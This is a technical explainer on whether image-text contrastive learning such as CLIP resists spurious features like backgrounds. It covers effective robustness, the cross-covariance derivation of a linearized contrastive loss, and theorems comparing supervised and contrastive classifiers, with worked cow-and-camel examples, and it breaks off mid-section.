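# Does image-text contrastive learning resist spurious features? The theoretical analyses and the experiments that test them

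## Image-text contrastive learning, spurious features and the question in dispute

Image-text contrastive learning trains two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, on captioned pictures taken mostly from the web. They are trained until each image scores as more similar to its own caption than to other images' captions. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs. On unfamiliar kinds of pictures, CLIP lost much less accuracy than the image classifiers of the time, which had learned from labels such as "cow" or "wolf".

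Researchers still disagree about why CLIP did well. The training method may be the reason. An ordinary classifier can rely on a shortcut, such as the grass around most photographed cows, and matching images to captions may discourage such shortcuts. Or the method may have mattered little, and CLIP may have done well because its training pictures were more varied. There are theorems supporting each explanation.

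### Training on a batch of pairs

An encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce embeddings with the same number of entries, so one can compare a picture with a sentence by computing their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

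Training goes batch by batch. Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities between every image and every caption:

| | "brown cow on grass" | "spotted cow on a beach" | "wolf in snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (brown cow) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Image 2 (spotted cow) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Image 3 (wolf) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The softmax contrastive loss converts each row into probabilities, and for image 1 the probability of the right caption is

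$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_{11}/\tau}}{e^{s_{11}/\tau}+e^{s_{12}/\tau}+e^{s_{13}/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that training adjusts along with everything else; the smaller it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts. With $\tau = 0.1$ the formula gives $e^5/(e^5+e^3+e^1) \approx 0.87$, and image 1 contributes $-\ln 0.87 \approx 0.14$ to the loss. The same calculation runs down each column, where one caption has three images to choose from. Averaging all six terms gives the loss for the batch:

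$$L = -\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

Training adjusts both encoders to lower $L$, which raises the diagonal entries and lowers the rest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared 32,768 correct pairings with about a billion incorrect ones.

This loss does not use class labels. Images 1 and 2 both show cows, but the loss still falls if the encoders make the brown cow's image less similar to the spotted cow's caption. Lowering that similarity from 0.3 to 0.2 raises $p_1$ from 0.87 to 0.94. Telling cows apart does not lower the loss of a classifier trained on the label "cow". Much of the theory depends on this difference, though most of it replaces the softmax loss with a simpler one that is linear in the similarities and has an exact solution.

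Once trained, the two encoders can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. One writes a prompt for each class ("a photo of a cow", "a photo of a wolf"), runs the prompts through the text encoder, and gives each image the class whose prompt embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. This is a linear classifier on the image embedding, with the prompt embeddings as its weights. Supervised learning, which here means training a classifier on images with class labels, would instead fit those weights to the labelled images.

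The wording of the prompt affects accuracy somewhat. ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, has one class for the bird and another for the construction machine, so the word "crane" alone is ambiguous. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before the class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 prompts. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a well-known supervised classifier, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

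### Cows on grass, cows on beaches

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give the standard illustration of a shortcut in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. A commercial image-labelling service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal. For another seaside cow, the closest label was "mammal". They then trained their own classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of animal pictures from camera sites it had trained on and 41% of those from new sites in the same region.

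The cow's shape is a core feature because it indicates the class in both training and test data. The grass is a spurious feature: it correlates with the class in the training data but not in general. The correlation is real within the training set, so a classifier learns it.

Let $y$ be the true class and $a$ the class that the background suggests. A test image with $a = y$, such as a cow on grass, is an agreement example, and one with $a \neq y$, such as a cow on sand, is a conflict example. Suppose 95% of the cows in the training images stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that tells them apart by background alone would score 95% on new images from the same source, which is its in-distribution accuracy. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on test data where each animal appears equally often on either background. This is an out-of-distribution accuracy, because the test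 data come from a different distribution than the training data. On the conflict examples alone, it would score zero. Because average accuracy can hide this failure, the theorems often bound accuracy on conflict examples separately.

### Accuracy beyond the trend line

Comparing two models by out-of-distribution accuracy alone has a drawback, because a better classifier tends to do better on ordinary and shifted test sets alike. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted accuracy on several shifted ones very well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern for satellite images and wildlife photographs. For ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure,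 a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models, with both accuracy scales stretched near 0 and 100%. Changing the architecture, training longer or adding more data of the same kind moved models along the line but rarely off it.

Effective robustness is the height above that line. If $\beta$ is the function that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, fitted to a set of baseline models, then the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

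$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)).$$

The fit usually uses log-odds, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ for an accuracy $x$. Suppose the line halves the odds of a right answer. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7%, on the shifted data. A model with 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the line predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models with these ordinary accuracies, the first scoring 75% under the shift and the second 76%. Against this line, the first has an effective robustness of +8.3 points and the second −5.8, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

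All this assumes that there is a line, but Miller and colleagues found none for tumour detection in tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on those slides. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the slope can even turn negative when labels are noisy and the data contain many nuisance features. Spurious features can also make the slope negative, which is a problem because they are what we want the measure to detect.

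### The 2021 observation

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural shifts of ImageNet, which are sets of unmodified images from other sources, such as sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and household objects at odd angles. A supervised ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet itself. Every zero-shot CLIP model was much more accurate on the shifted images than the trend among ImageNet-trained classifiers would predict from its ImageNet accuracy, and the best shrank the gap between ImageNet and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

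Then they kept the image encoder fixed and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings with ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on the renditions and 2.8 on the sketches, and improved clearly only on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet. Accuracy under shift was now only slightly above the trend line. Classifiers fitted to only a few labelled examples per class kept some of the original advantage over the trend line, but it shrank as the number of examples grew.

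The encoder was the same before and after, so any robustness that disappeared had depended on how the final classifier used the embeddings. Radford and colleagues asked whether the 9.2 points came from exploiting spurious correlations but did not answer the question. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) bears on it more directly. The paper orders the images of each class by how strongly they display spurious cues and measures effective robustness from the top of the ranking to the bottom. This robustness also dropped significantly when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels replaced CLIP's prompts.

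How much effective robustness remains after training on labels is less settled than the 2021 result suggests. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 CLIP image encoders before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which adjusts the encoder as well as the final layer. Effective robustness fell but stayed significant for almost all the pre-training datasets.

### Images, loss, captions or prompts

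CLIP differed from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, listed five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, language during training, language at test time through prompts, and the contrastive loss. Size alone is unlikely to be the cause, because training on more or less of the same data moves models along the trend line.

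The kind of images CLIP trained on is a much better explanation for its robustness. A large crawl of the web contains cows on beaches and cows in cartoons, so grass is a less reliable cue for recognizing cows, whatever loss the model is trained with. A cruder version of this explanation is that CLIP had trained on near copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests that idea by removing the training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's images do, then training again. The new models lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than ImageNet models of matching performance.

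The argument for the contrastive loss depends on the two cows in the batch of three. If the encoder is trained to tell them apart, it has to represent what varies among cows, which may make it depend less on a uniform green background. Captions might help because "brown cow on grass" names the animal and the grass separately, while a label gives one word for the whole picture. But captions might also hurt if nearly every one that mentions a cow also mentions grass.

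A prompted zero-shot classifier has no weights fitted to ImageNet, so it cannot learn patterns peculiar to ImageNet. Prompting also let Radford and colleagues write new class names for each test set, while an ImageNet classifier was limited to its 1,000 fixed classes. Tailored names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from a few test sets whose categories did not match ImageNet's.

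These causes are hard to separate because captions also make it easy to collect varied images. Fang and colleagues concluded from controlled experiments that the training images explain almost all of the gain. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, replied with theorems in which the loss and detailed captions also matter. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, then argued, with a theorem and a new test set, that the contrastive objective gives no extra protection.

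### Three different claims

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "robust", which is used for at least three claims about CLIP: that it ignores spurious features, that it relies on them less than a supervised model would, and that it has effective robustness. One of these claims can be true of a model even if the others are false.

Spurious features do affect CLIP. Wang and colleagues collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background. One CLIP model recognized 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. They had chosen the animals and backgrounds because this model did worse on them, so its drop is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the 20 other CLIP models they report also lost accuracy, by 9.4 to 24.2 points.

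The background does not account for all of that loss. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of it to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), two of the CLIP models still had gaps of around 10 and 6 points with a method that masks out the background. Waterbirds, a test set of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, provides a cleaner comparison. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. It correctly classified 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water.

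Whether CLIP relies on spurious features less than supervised models do depends on which model's spurious features the test set contains. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP models separated true members of a class from spurious distractors better than linear classifiers did, but it also lists more than 220 failure cases, some of them spurious visual correlations. On Wang and colleagues' animal photographs, spurious features hurt ImageNet classifiers less than CLIP. Both results are unsurprising, because the older test sets were developed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models and the animal photographs around those of a CLIP model. Radford and colleagues had warned in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit any spurious correlation its pre-training data share with the test data. Crediting the contrastive objective itself with any advantage would require training both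 kinds of model on the same images.

Effective robustness depends on the baseline and on which test set counts as in-distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs. The CLIP models mostly lay above the ImageNet models when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below them when it showed accuracy on held-out YFCC images. When Shi and colleagues controlled for both accuracies, CLIP's advantage shrank. The advantage also varies with the type of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports large gains on natural shifts but none on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions.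 A model may also lie above the line on sketches simply because it has trained on sketches, whether or not it relies on spurious features such as grass in the background.

Xue and colleagues argue that contrastive learning both relies less on spurious features and has effective robustness. In both of their theoretical settings, supervised learning does at least as well as contrastive learning in distribution and worse out of distribution, so the contrastive model lies above any rising trend line through the supervised model. The inference is sound, but the only shift in those settings breaks the link between one kind of spurious feature and the class, while a switch from photographs to sketches changes much more.

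## How a simplified contrastive loss reduces to a covariance matrix

Proving whether a contrastive model relies on the cow or the grass requires knowing what its trained encoders compute, but CLIP's softmax loss gives no simple formula for that. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for linear encoders trained with a simpler loss. In that setting, the similarity between an image and a caption depends on the training data only through the cross-covariance matrix, whose entries measure how strongly each image feature varies together with each caption feature. Xue and colleagues prove their robustness theorems by calculating these entries for different kinds of training data.

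### Images and captions from the same features

The model starts with a list of numbers $z$ that describes a scene. One number might say how clearly a cow is visible, another whether the ground is grass or sand. The encoders never receive $z$ itself. They receive an image $x_I$ and a caption $x_T$, two long vectors that depend linearly on the features, plus noise:

$$x_I = D_I u + \xi_I, \qquad x_T = D_T v + \xi_T.$$

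The vectors $u$ and $v$ contain the features as they appear in the image and the caption, respectively. In the simplest case both equal $z$, but a caption can omit some features. The fixed matrices $D_I$ and $D_T$ map features to pixels and words. Each matrix has orthonormal columns, so without noise one could recover the features exactly. The noise terms $\xi_I$ and $\xi_T$ have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the features.

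Xue and colleagues use two distributions for $z$. Grass is correlated with cows in the training distribution but not in what they call the true distribution. Only the distribution of $z$ changes between training and test, while $D_I$ and $D_T$ stay the same.

The encoders are matrices $W_I$ and $W_T$, which turn an image and a caption into embeddings of the same size. The similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ is the inner product of their embeddings:

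$$s_{ij} = (W_I x_{I,i})^\top (W_T x_{T,j}) = x_{I,i}^\top M x_{T,j}, \qquad M = W_I^\top W_T.$$

The two encoders affect the similarities only through their product $M$, so it is enough to find the best $M$.

### From the loss to the matrix

For $n$ training pairs, the linearized contrastive loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|M\|_F^2,$$

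where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$ and $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. As in CLIP's loss, true pairs should outscore mismatched ones. The penalty is necessary because the rest of the loss has no minimum. If some $M$ makes that part negative, $10M$ makes it ten times as negative.

To find the minimum, first collect the terms. Every mismatched similarity appears twice in the double sum, so the part before the penalty is the average similarity of the mismatched pairs minus the average similarity of the true pairs:

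$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s_{ij}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ii}.$$

Each $s_{ij}$ is a sum of entries of $M$, each multiplied by one coordinate of the image and one of the caption. Gathering everything that multiplies the entry $M_{ab}$ turns the expression into $-\sum_{a,b} M_{ab}S_{ab}$, where

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_{I,i}x_{T,i}^\top-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}x_{I,i}x_{T,j}^\top=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i(x_{I,i}-\bar x_I)(x_{T,i}-\bar x_T)^\top.$$

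The bars denote averages over the training set. $S$ is the cross-covariance matrix of the raw images and captions. Its entry $S_{ab}$ is positive if image coordinate $a$ tends to be above its average when caption coordinate $b$ is above its own. Apart from a constant factor, the only effect of the mismatched pairs on $S$ is to subtract the averages.

The loss is now a separate quadratic in each entry of $M$, and completing the square gives

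$$-M_{ab}S_{ab}+\frac{\lambda}{2}M_{ab}^2=\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(M_{ab}-\frac{S_{ab}}{\lambda}\Big)^2-\frac{S_{ab}^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The last term does not depend on $M$, so the minimum is at $M=S/\lambda$, provided the embeddings are large enough for $M$ to take that value.

It remains to get from pixels and words back to features. With many training pairs the noise averages out, and $S$ approaches $D_I C D_T^\top$, where $C_{ab}$ is the covariance of image feature $a$ with caption feature $b$. For a new image with features $u$ and a new text with features $v$, the matrices $D_I$ and $D_T$ cancel because of their perpendicular columns, which leaves a similarity of about $u^\top C v/\lambda$. The factor $1/\lambda$ multiplies all scores alike and cannot change which prompt wins. Xue and colleagues drop it in their Lemma 3.2:

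$$\text{score}(u,v)\approx u^\top C v=\sum_a\sum_b C_{ab}\,u_a v_b.$$

They define $C$ without subtracting the means, which makes no difference in their examples because every feature has mean zero. They also bound the error in $M$ for data with one core and one spurious feature. If the noise has a fixed size, the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many pairs.

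Nakada and colleagues had used the formula to study robustness to wrong captions. Captions that belong to unrelated images contribute nothing to the covariance on average. If 30% of the captions are wrong, every entry of $C$ falls to about 70% of its value and the same prompts still score highest, although the encoders need more data to reach the same accuracy. We can learn little from this about spurious features such as grass, because their model has none. It treats whatever an image and its caption share as something to learn, so the encoders would recover the grass along with the cow.

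### A cow on sand, scored by hand

Take 20 invented training pictures, 10 of cows and 10 of camels. The core feature is positive for cows and negative for camels, and it is larger in size when the animal's shape is clearer. The spurious feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Eight of the ten cows stand on grass and eight of the ten camels on sand:

| Core feature | Pictures on grass (+1) | Pictures on sand (−1) |
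|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (clear cow) | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 (faint cow) | 4 | 1 |
| −0.5 (faint camel) | 1 | 4 |
| −1.5 (clear camel) | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the captions report both features in full, so $u = v = z$. Both features average zero, and each entry of $C$ is then the average of a product. The square of the core feature is 0.25 for half the pictures and 2.25 for the other half, which averages 1.25. The square of the background feature is always 1. For core times background, the 16 typical pictures add up to 16 and the four unusual ones to −4, and $12/20 = 0.6$. Therefore

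$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

(The formula for $S$ divides by 19 instead of 20, which rescales all the entries equally.)

A faint cow on sand has the features $u=(0.5,-1)$. Suppose the prompt for "cow" has the features $(1,0)$ and the prompt for "camel" has $(-1,0)$. The cow prompt then scores $1.25\times0.5+0.6\times(-1)=0.025$ and the camel prompt scores −0.025, so the model classifies this image correctly, but by a small margin. For a clear cow on sand, the scores are 1.275 and −1.275.

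The weight of 0.6 on the background comes from the off-diagonal entry of $C$. Grass in a training image tends to go with "cow" in its caption, so grass in a new image raises the score of the cow prompt. The model still uses the background, and it classifies all the cows on sand correctly only because the weight on the animal is about twice as large.

### Why the prompt has no grass in it

The zero in the prompt $(1,0)$ is an assumption. Xue and colleagues model the prompt for a class as a noiseless caption whose features are the class's average in the true distribution. There, half the cows stand on grass and half on sand, so +1 and −1 cancel. Averaging over the training pictures instead would give $(1,0.6)$ for cows and $(-1,-0.6)$ for camels. The cow prompt would then score an image at $1.61u_1+1.2u_2$ instead of $1.25u_1+0.6u_2$:

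| Image | Score with cow prompt $(1,0)$ | Score with cow prompt $(1,0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cow on grass | 2.475 | 3.615 |
| Faint cow on grass | 1.225 | 2.005 |
| Clear cow on sand | 1.275 | 1.215 |
| Faint cow on sand | 0.025 | −0.395 |

The camel prompt's scores are the same numbers with the opposite sign, so a negative score in the table means the model misclassifies the image. With the second prompt, the model classifies the faint cow on sand as a camel, although the encoders are the same. When the prompt contains some grass, the background also affects the score through the bottom-right entry of $C$, which measures how strongly grass in images goes with grass in captions. If the prompt's grass component is zero, that entry has no effect on the score, however large it is.

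So the prompt carries information about the true distribution that the training data do not contain, and a classifier fitted to the training labels lacks this information. Part of any advantage the theorems give to contrastive learning comes from the prompt. Xue and colleagues agree that zero-shot classification is crucial. They argue that a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings would reintroduce the weaknesses of supervised learning.

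"A photo of a cow" mentions neither grass nor sand, so it is natural to assume that its background feature is zero. Xue and colleagues also compare their prompt to averaging over templates such as "a good photo of a" and "a bad photo of a", but those templates vary the photo's quality, not its scenery. Real prompts can differ from the class average in other ways. *From What to How* found that compound names such as "Egyptian cat" repeatedly caused errors, and that CLIP did significantly worse than linear classifiers where the wording was ambiguous.

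### What the linear model leaves out

The largest simplification is replacing the softmax loss with a linear one. *CovMatch* (Lee and Chung, 2025) shows that the linear loss approximates the softmax loss when the temperature $\tau$ is high, because $e^{s/\tau}$ is then close to $1+s/\tau$, where $s$ is the similarity. The approximation is poor at a low temperature. With $s=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, as in the earlier batch of three, the exponential is about 148 and its approximation is 6.

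The linear loss drops the extra weight that CLIP's softmax loss puts on confusing pairs. Nakada and colleagues showed that each training step on CLIP's loss also follows a cross-covariance matrix, but with the pairs weighted by their current softmax probabilities. In the batch of three, their formula gives a weight of 0.19 to the brown cow's image with the spotted cow's caption, and 0.03 to the same image with the wolf's caption. The softmax loss therefore pushes the two cows apart about six times as hard as the cow and the wolf, while the linear loss pushes equally on both pairs. The softmax weights also change as the encoders improve, so the matrix to solve for is no longer fixed.

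The linear model also omits CLIP's scaling of every embedding to length 1. In the cow example, this would not change predictions at test time, because the two prompts have embeddings of equal length and rescaling an image's embedding multiplies all its scores by the same number. It could matter in training, where CLIP's encoders cannot raise a similarity by making the embeddings longer. Xue and colleagues tested their theory on coloured digits with CLIP's softmax loss, but again without normalization.

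The embeddings must also be large enough, and Xue and colleagues assume at least as many embedding dimensions as features. Nakada and colleagues showed that with fewer dimensions, the encoders learn the closest approximation to $S/\lambda$ that fits, which keeps the strongest joint patterns and drops the rest. In the cow example, the strongest pattern is a mixture of animal and background. If the embedding has a single dimension, the cow prompt's weights change from 1.25 and 0.6 to about 1.05 and 0.85, and the faint cow on sand scores −0.33. Too few dimensions can therefore make a model depend more on the background with the same training data. The example doesn't show whether this happens in real models, but embedding size does affect their performance. When Lee and Chung reduced the shared embedding from 2,304 dimensions to 256, their average score for matching images with captions fell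 from 30.5 to 16.1.

Real encoders are not linear, and no fixed matrix maps the word "cow" to pixels. But one can still apply the derivation to the last layer of each network, with $x_I$ and $x_T$ standing for the outputs of the layers below. Lee and Chung do this to compress a large captioned dataset into a few hundred synthetic pairs. They hold the lower layers fixed at each step and adjust the synthetic pairs until their cross-covariance matrix resembles that of the real data. They then trained networks, including the lower layers, on 500 such pairs. These networks averaged 38.4 on an image-caption matching test, compared with 31.6 for the best earlier method. The matrix therefore seems to hold much of the information nonlinear encoders need for matching. However, part of the gain came from involving the whole text encoder in the compression, and the test did not separate core features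 from spurious ones.

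## Case 1: a core feature that varies more than the background

In the cow and camel example, an image's score depended about twice as much on the animal as on the background. Xue and colleagues formalize this in a theorem. In their first data model, the core feature varies a lot from picture to picture, while the spurious feature hardly varies. They show that on such data a supervised classifier gets most conflict examples wrong, while a contrastive model gets most of them right.

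### Two features with different spreads

The class $y$ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal probability. The background $a$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The two features scatter around these values:

$$z_{\text{core}}\sim N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad z_{\text{spu}}\sim N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2).$$

$N(m,s^2)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. In the training data, $a=y$ with probability $p$, which is close to 1. In the true distribution, the probability is one half, so half of the test images are conflict examples. The captions describe both features in full.

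For $n$ training pairs, Xue and colleagues assume the following:

- The spread of the core feature, $\sigma_{\text{core}}$, is at least 1 and stays bounded as $n$ grows.
- The spread of the spurious feature, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.
- The probability $p$ approaches 1.
- Images and captions have at least on the order of $n$ dimensions.
- The noise level in each grows no faster than $\log n$.

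The supervised result needs most of the strict assumptions. The contrastive theorem also holds for any $p$ between one half and 1, and it only requires the background's spread to be clearly smaller than the animal's.

With $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, about one cow in six has a negative core feature, so its shape suggests "camel". The background carries no information about the label in the true distribution, so even the best classifier, which uses only the sign of the core feature, is right 84.1% of the time.

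### Why a supervised classifier uses the grass

Theorem 4.3 limits the accuracy of supervised learning on conflict examples to at most one third, so overall accuracy is at most two thirds even if every agreement example is classified correctly. Xue and colleagues take the result from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which gives the conditions as explicit numbers. The training set must contain at least 100 conflict examples, and at most one image in 2,001 can be a conflict example, so the set needs at least 200,100 images. At that size, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$ can be at most about 0.06.

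The proof concerns overparameterized classifiers, which have more adjustable weights than training examples and can therefore fit every example, including the exceptions. Many sets of weights do this. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches a particular one, up to scale: the smallest weights that still give every training image a score of at least 1 for its own class,

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

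The noise in the images allows the classifier to memorize them individually. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different images are nearly perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one image's noise vector to the weight vector $w$ changes that image's score and almost no other. If each noise vector has squared length $s^2$, raising a single score by $m$ this way adds $m^2/s^2$ to $\|w\|^2$.

Suppose there are 200,000 agreement images and 100 conflict images, with $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$ and $\sigma_{\text{spu}}=0$. A classifier that puts a weight of 1 on the background and none on the animal gives each agreement image a score of exactly 1 and each conflict image −1. It has to raise 100 scores by 2, which adds $400/s^2$. A classifier that uses only the animal gives most training images a score below 1, because many cows look only faintly like cows. Even with the best weight on the animal,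 its corrections add about $92{,}000/s^2$, far more than the background classifier's. Sagawa and colleagues prove the general result that the total added by corrections grows with the number of exceptions when the classifier uses the background, and with the size of the whole training set when it uses the animal.

Memorization is only part of the explanation, though. In these training data the background indicates the right class 2,000 times out of 2,001, while the animal does so 84% of the time. A classifier that computed the exact training probabilities would use log-odds of about $2z_{\text{core}}+7.6z_{\text{spu}}$, since $\ln 2000\approx7.6$. It would get only 0.3% of conflict examples right, even though it memorizes nothing. The usual remedy is to give the rare combinations of animal and background more weight in the loss, which removes the second term. Sagawa and colleagues prove that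 this keeps the error below 25% on every combination for a model with no noise dimensions to memorize with. It fails for the overparameterized model, because reweighting the examples does not change which parameters are the smallest that fit the training data.

They found the same pattern in real images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being a woman, they trained networks to recognize blond hair. With reweighting, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst combination of hair colour and gender, and the large networks exceeded 60%. When they instead kept only 3.4% of the training images, so that the four combinations were equally common, a large network's error was 15.1%. Changing the mix of images therefore reduced the supervised model's worst-case error without captions or a contrastive loss.

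There is also some evidence of memorization inside deep networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on the exceptions during training but have very little effect on accuracy on the majority.

### The contrastive weights

For the contrastive model, all we need is the cross-covariance matrix. Both features average zero over the training set. The square of the core feature averages $1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, where the 1 comes from the difference between the classes and the rest from variation within each class. The product of the two features averages $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. Therefore

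$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 & 2p-1\\ 2p-1 & 1+\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cow prompt has the features $(1,0)$ and the camel prompt $(-1,0)$. An image's score with the cow prompt is

$$(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}},$$

and the model answers "cow" when this is positive. Write $A$ for the weight on the animal, $1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, and $B$ for the weight on the background, $2p-1$. For a cow on sand, the score is normally distributed with mean $A-B$. Its chance of being positive is

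$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{A-B}{\sqrt{A^2\sigma_{\text{core}}^2+B^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. This is the accuracy on conflict examples in Theorem 4.4, apart from an error term that vanishes as the training set grows.

When $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, the weights approach 2 for the animal and 1 for the background as $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$ approaches 0 and $p$ approaches 1. In this limit, a cow on sand scores $2(1+g)-1=1+2g$, where $g$ is a standard normal variable, so the model is right whenever $g>-0.5$, which happens 69.1% of the time. A cow on grass scores $3+2g$, and the model is right 93.3% of the time. The average of the two is 81.2%, about three points below the ceiling.

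It would be easy to conclude that more variation in the animal always helps. The same formula gives a more complicated answer:

| $\sigma_{\text{core}}$ | Conflict examples | Agreement examples | Overall | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 100.0% | 82.8% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

As the animal varies more, the model relies on it more, but the animal also becomes less predictive of the class. In this limit, the contrastive model's accuracy on conflict examples is $\Phi\big(\sigma_{\text{core}}/(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\big)$, which peaks at 69.1% when $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$. At larger spreads, the model's accuracy comes close to the best possible accuracy mainly because the best possible accuracy falls.

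The formula also shows why the two methods treat rare exceptions so differently. When the share of agreement examples in training rises from 95% to 99.95%, the contrastive weight on the background goes from 0.9 to 0.999 and can never exceed 1. The log-odds that a supervised classifier is trying to match go from 2.9 to 7.6 and have no upper limit. (The cap of 1 depends on grass and sand being coded as +1 and −1; a stronger spurious feature would get a larger weight.)

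### Telling two cows apart

Variation within a class adds to the weight on the animal because that weight then helps separate true pairs from mismatched pairs of the same class. In the earlier example, the clear cow and the faint cow have core features of 1.5 and 0.5, and both stand on grass. If the encoders put a weight of 1 on the animal and none on the background, the similarity of an image and a caption is the product of their core features. The similarities of the two true pairs add up to $1.5^2+0.5^2=2.5$, and those of the two mismatched pairs add up to $2\times1.5\times0.5=1.5$. The true pairs score higher, so weight on the animal lowers the contrastive loss. If the weight is on the background instead, all four products are 1, so the loss does not fall.

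Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting because it compares each image with the captions of other images in the same class. For a supervised classifier, the difference between the two cows is only a source of error.

One can work out how much these comparisons contribute by changing which mismatched pairs enter the linearized loss. With $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$ and the same limits as before, the results are:

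| Mismatched pairs in the loss | Weights, animal to background | Conflict examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class only | 1 to 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| All | 2 to 1 | 69.1% | 81.2% |
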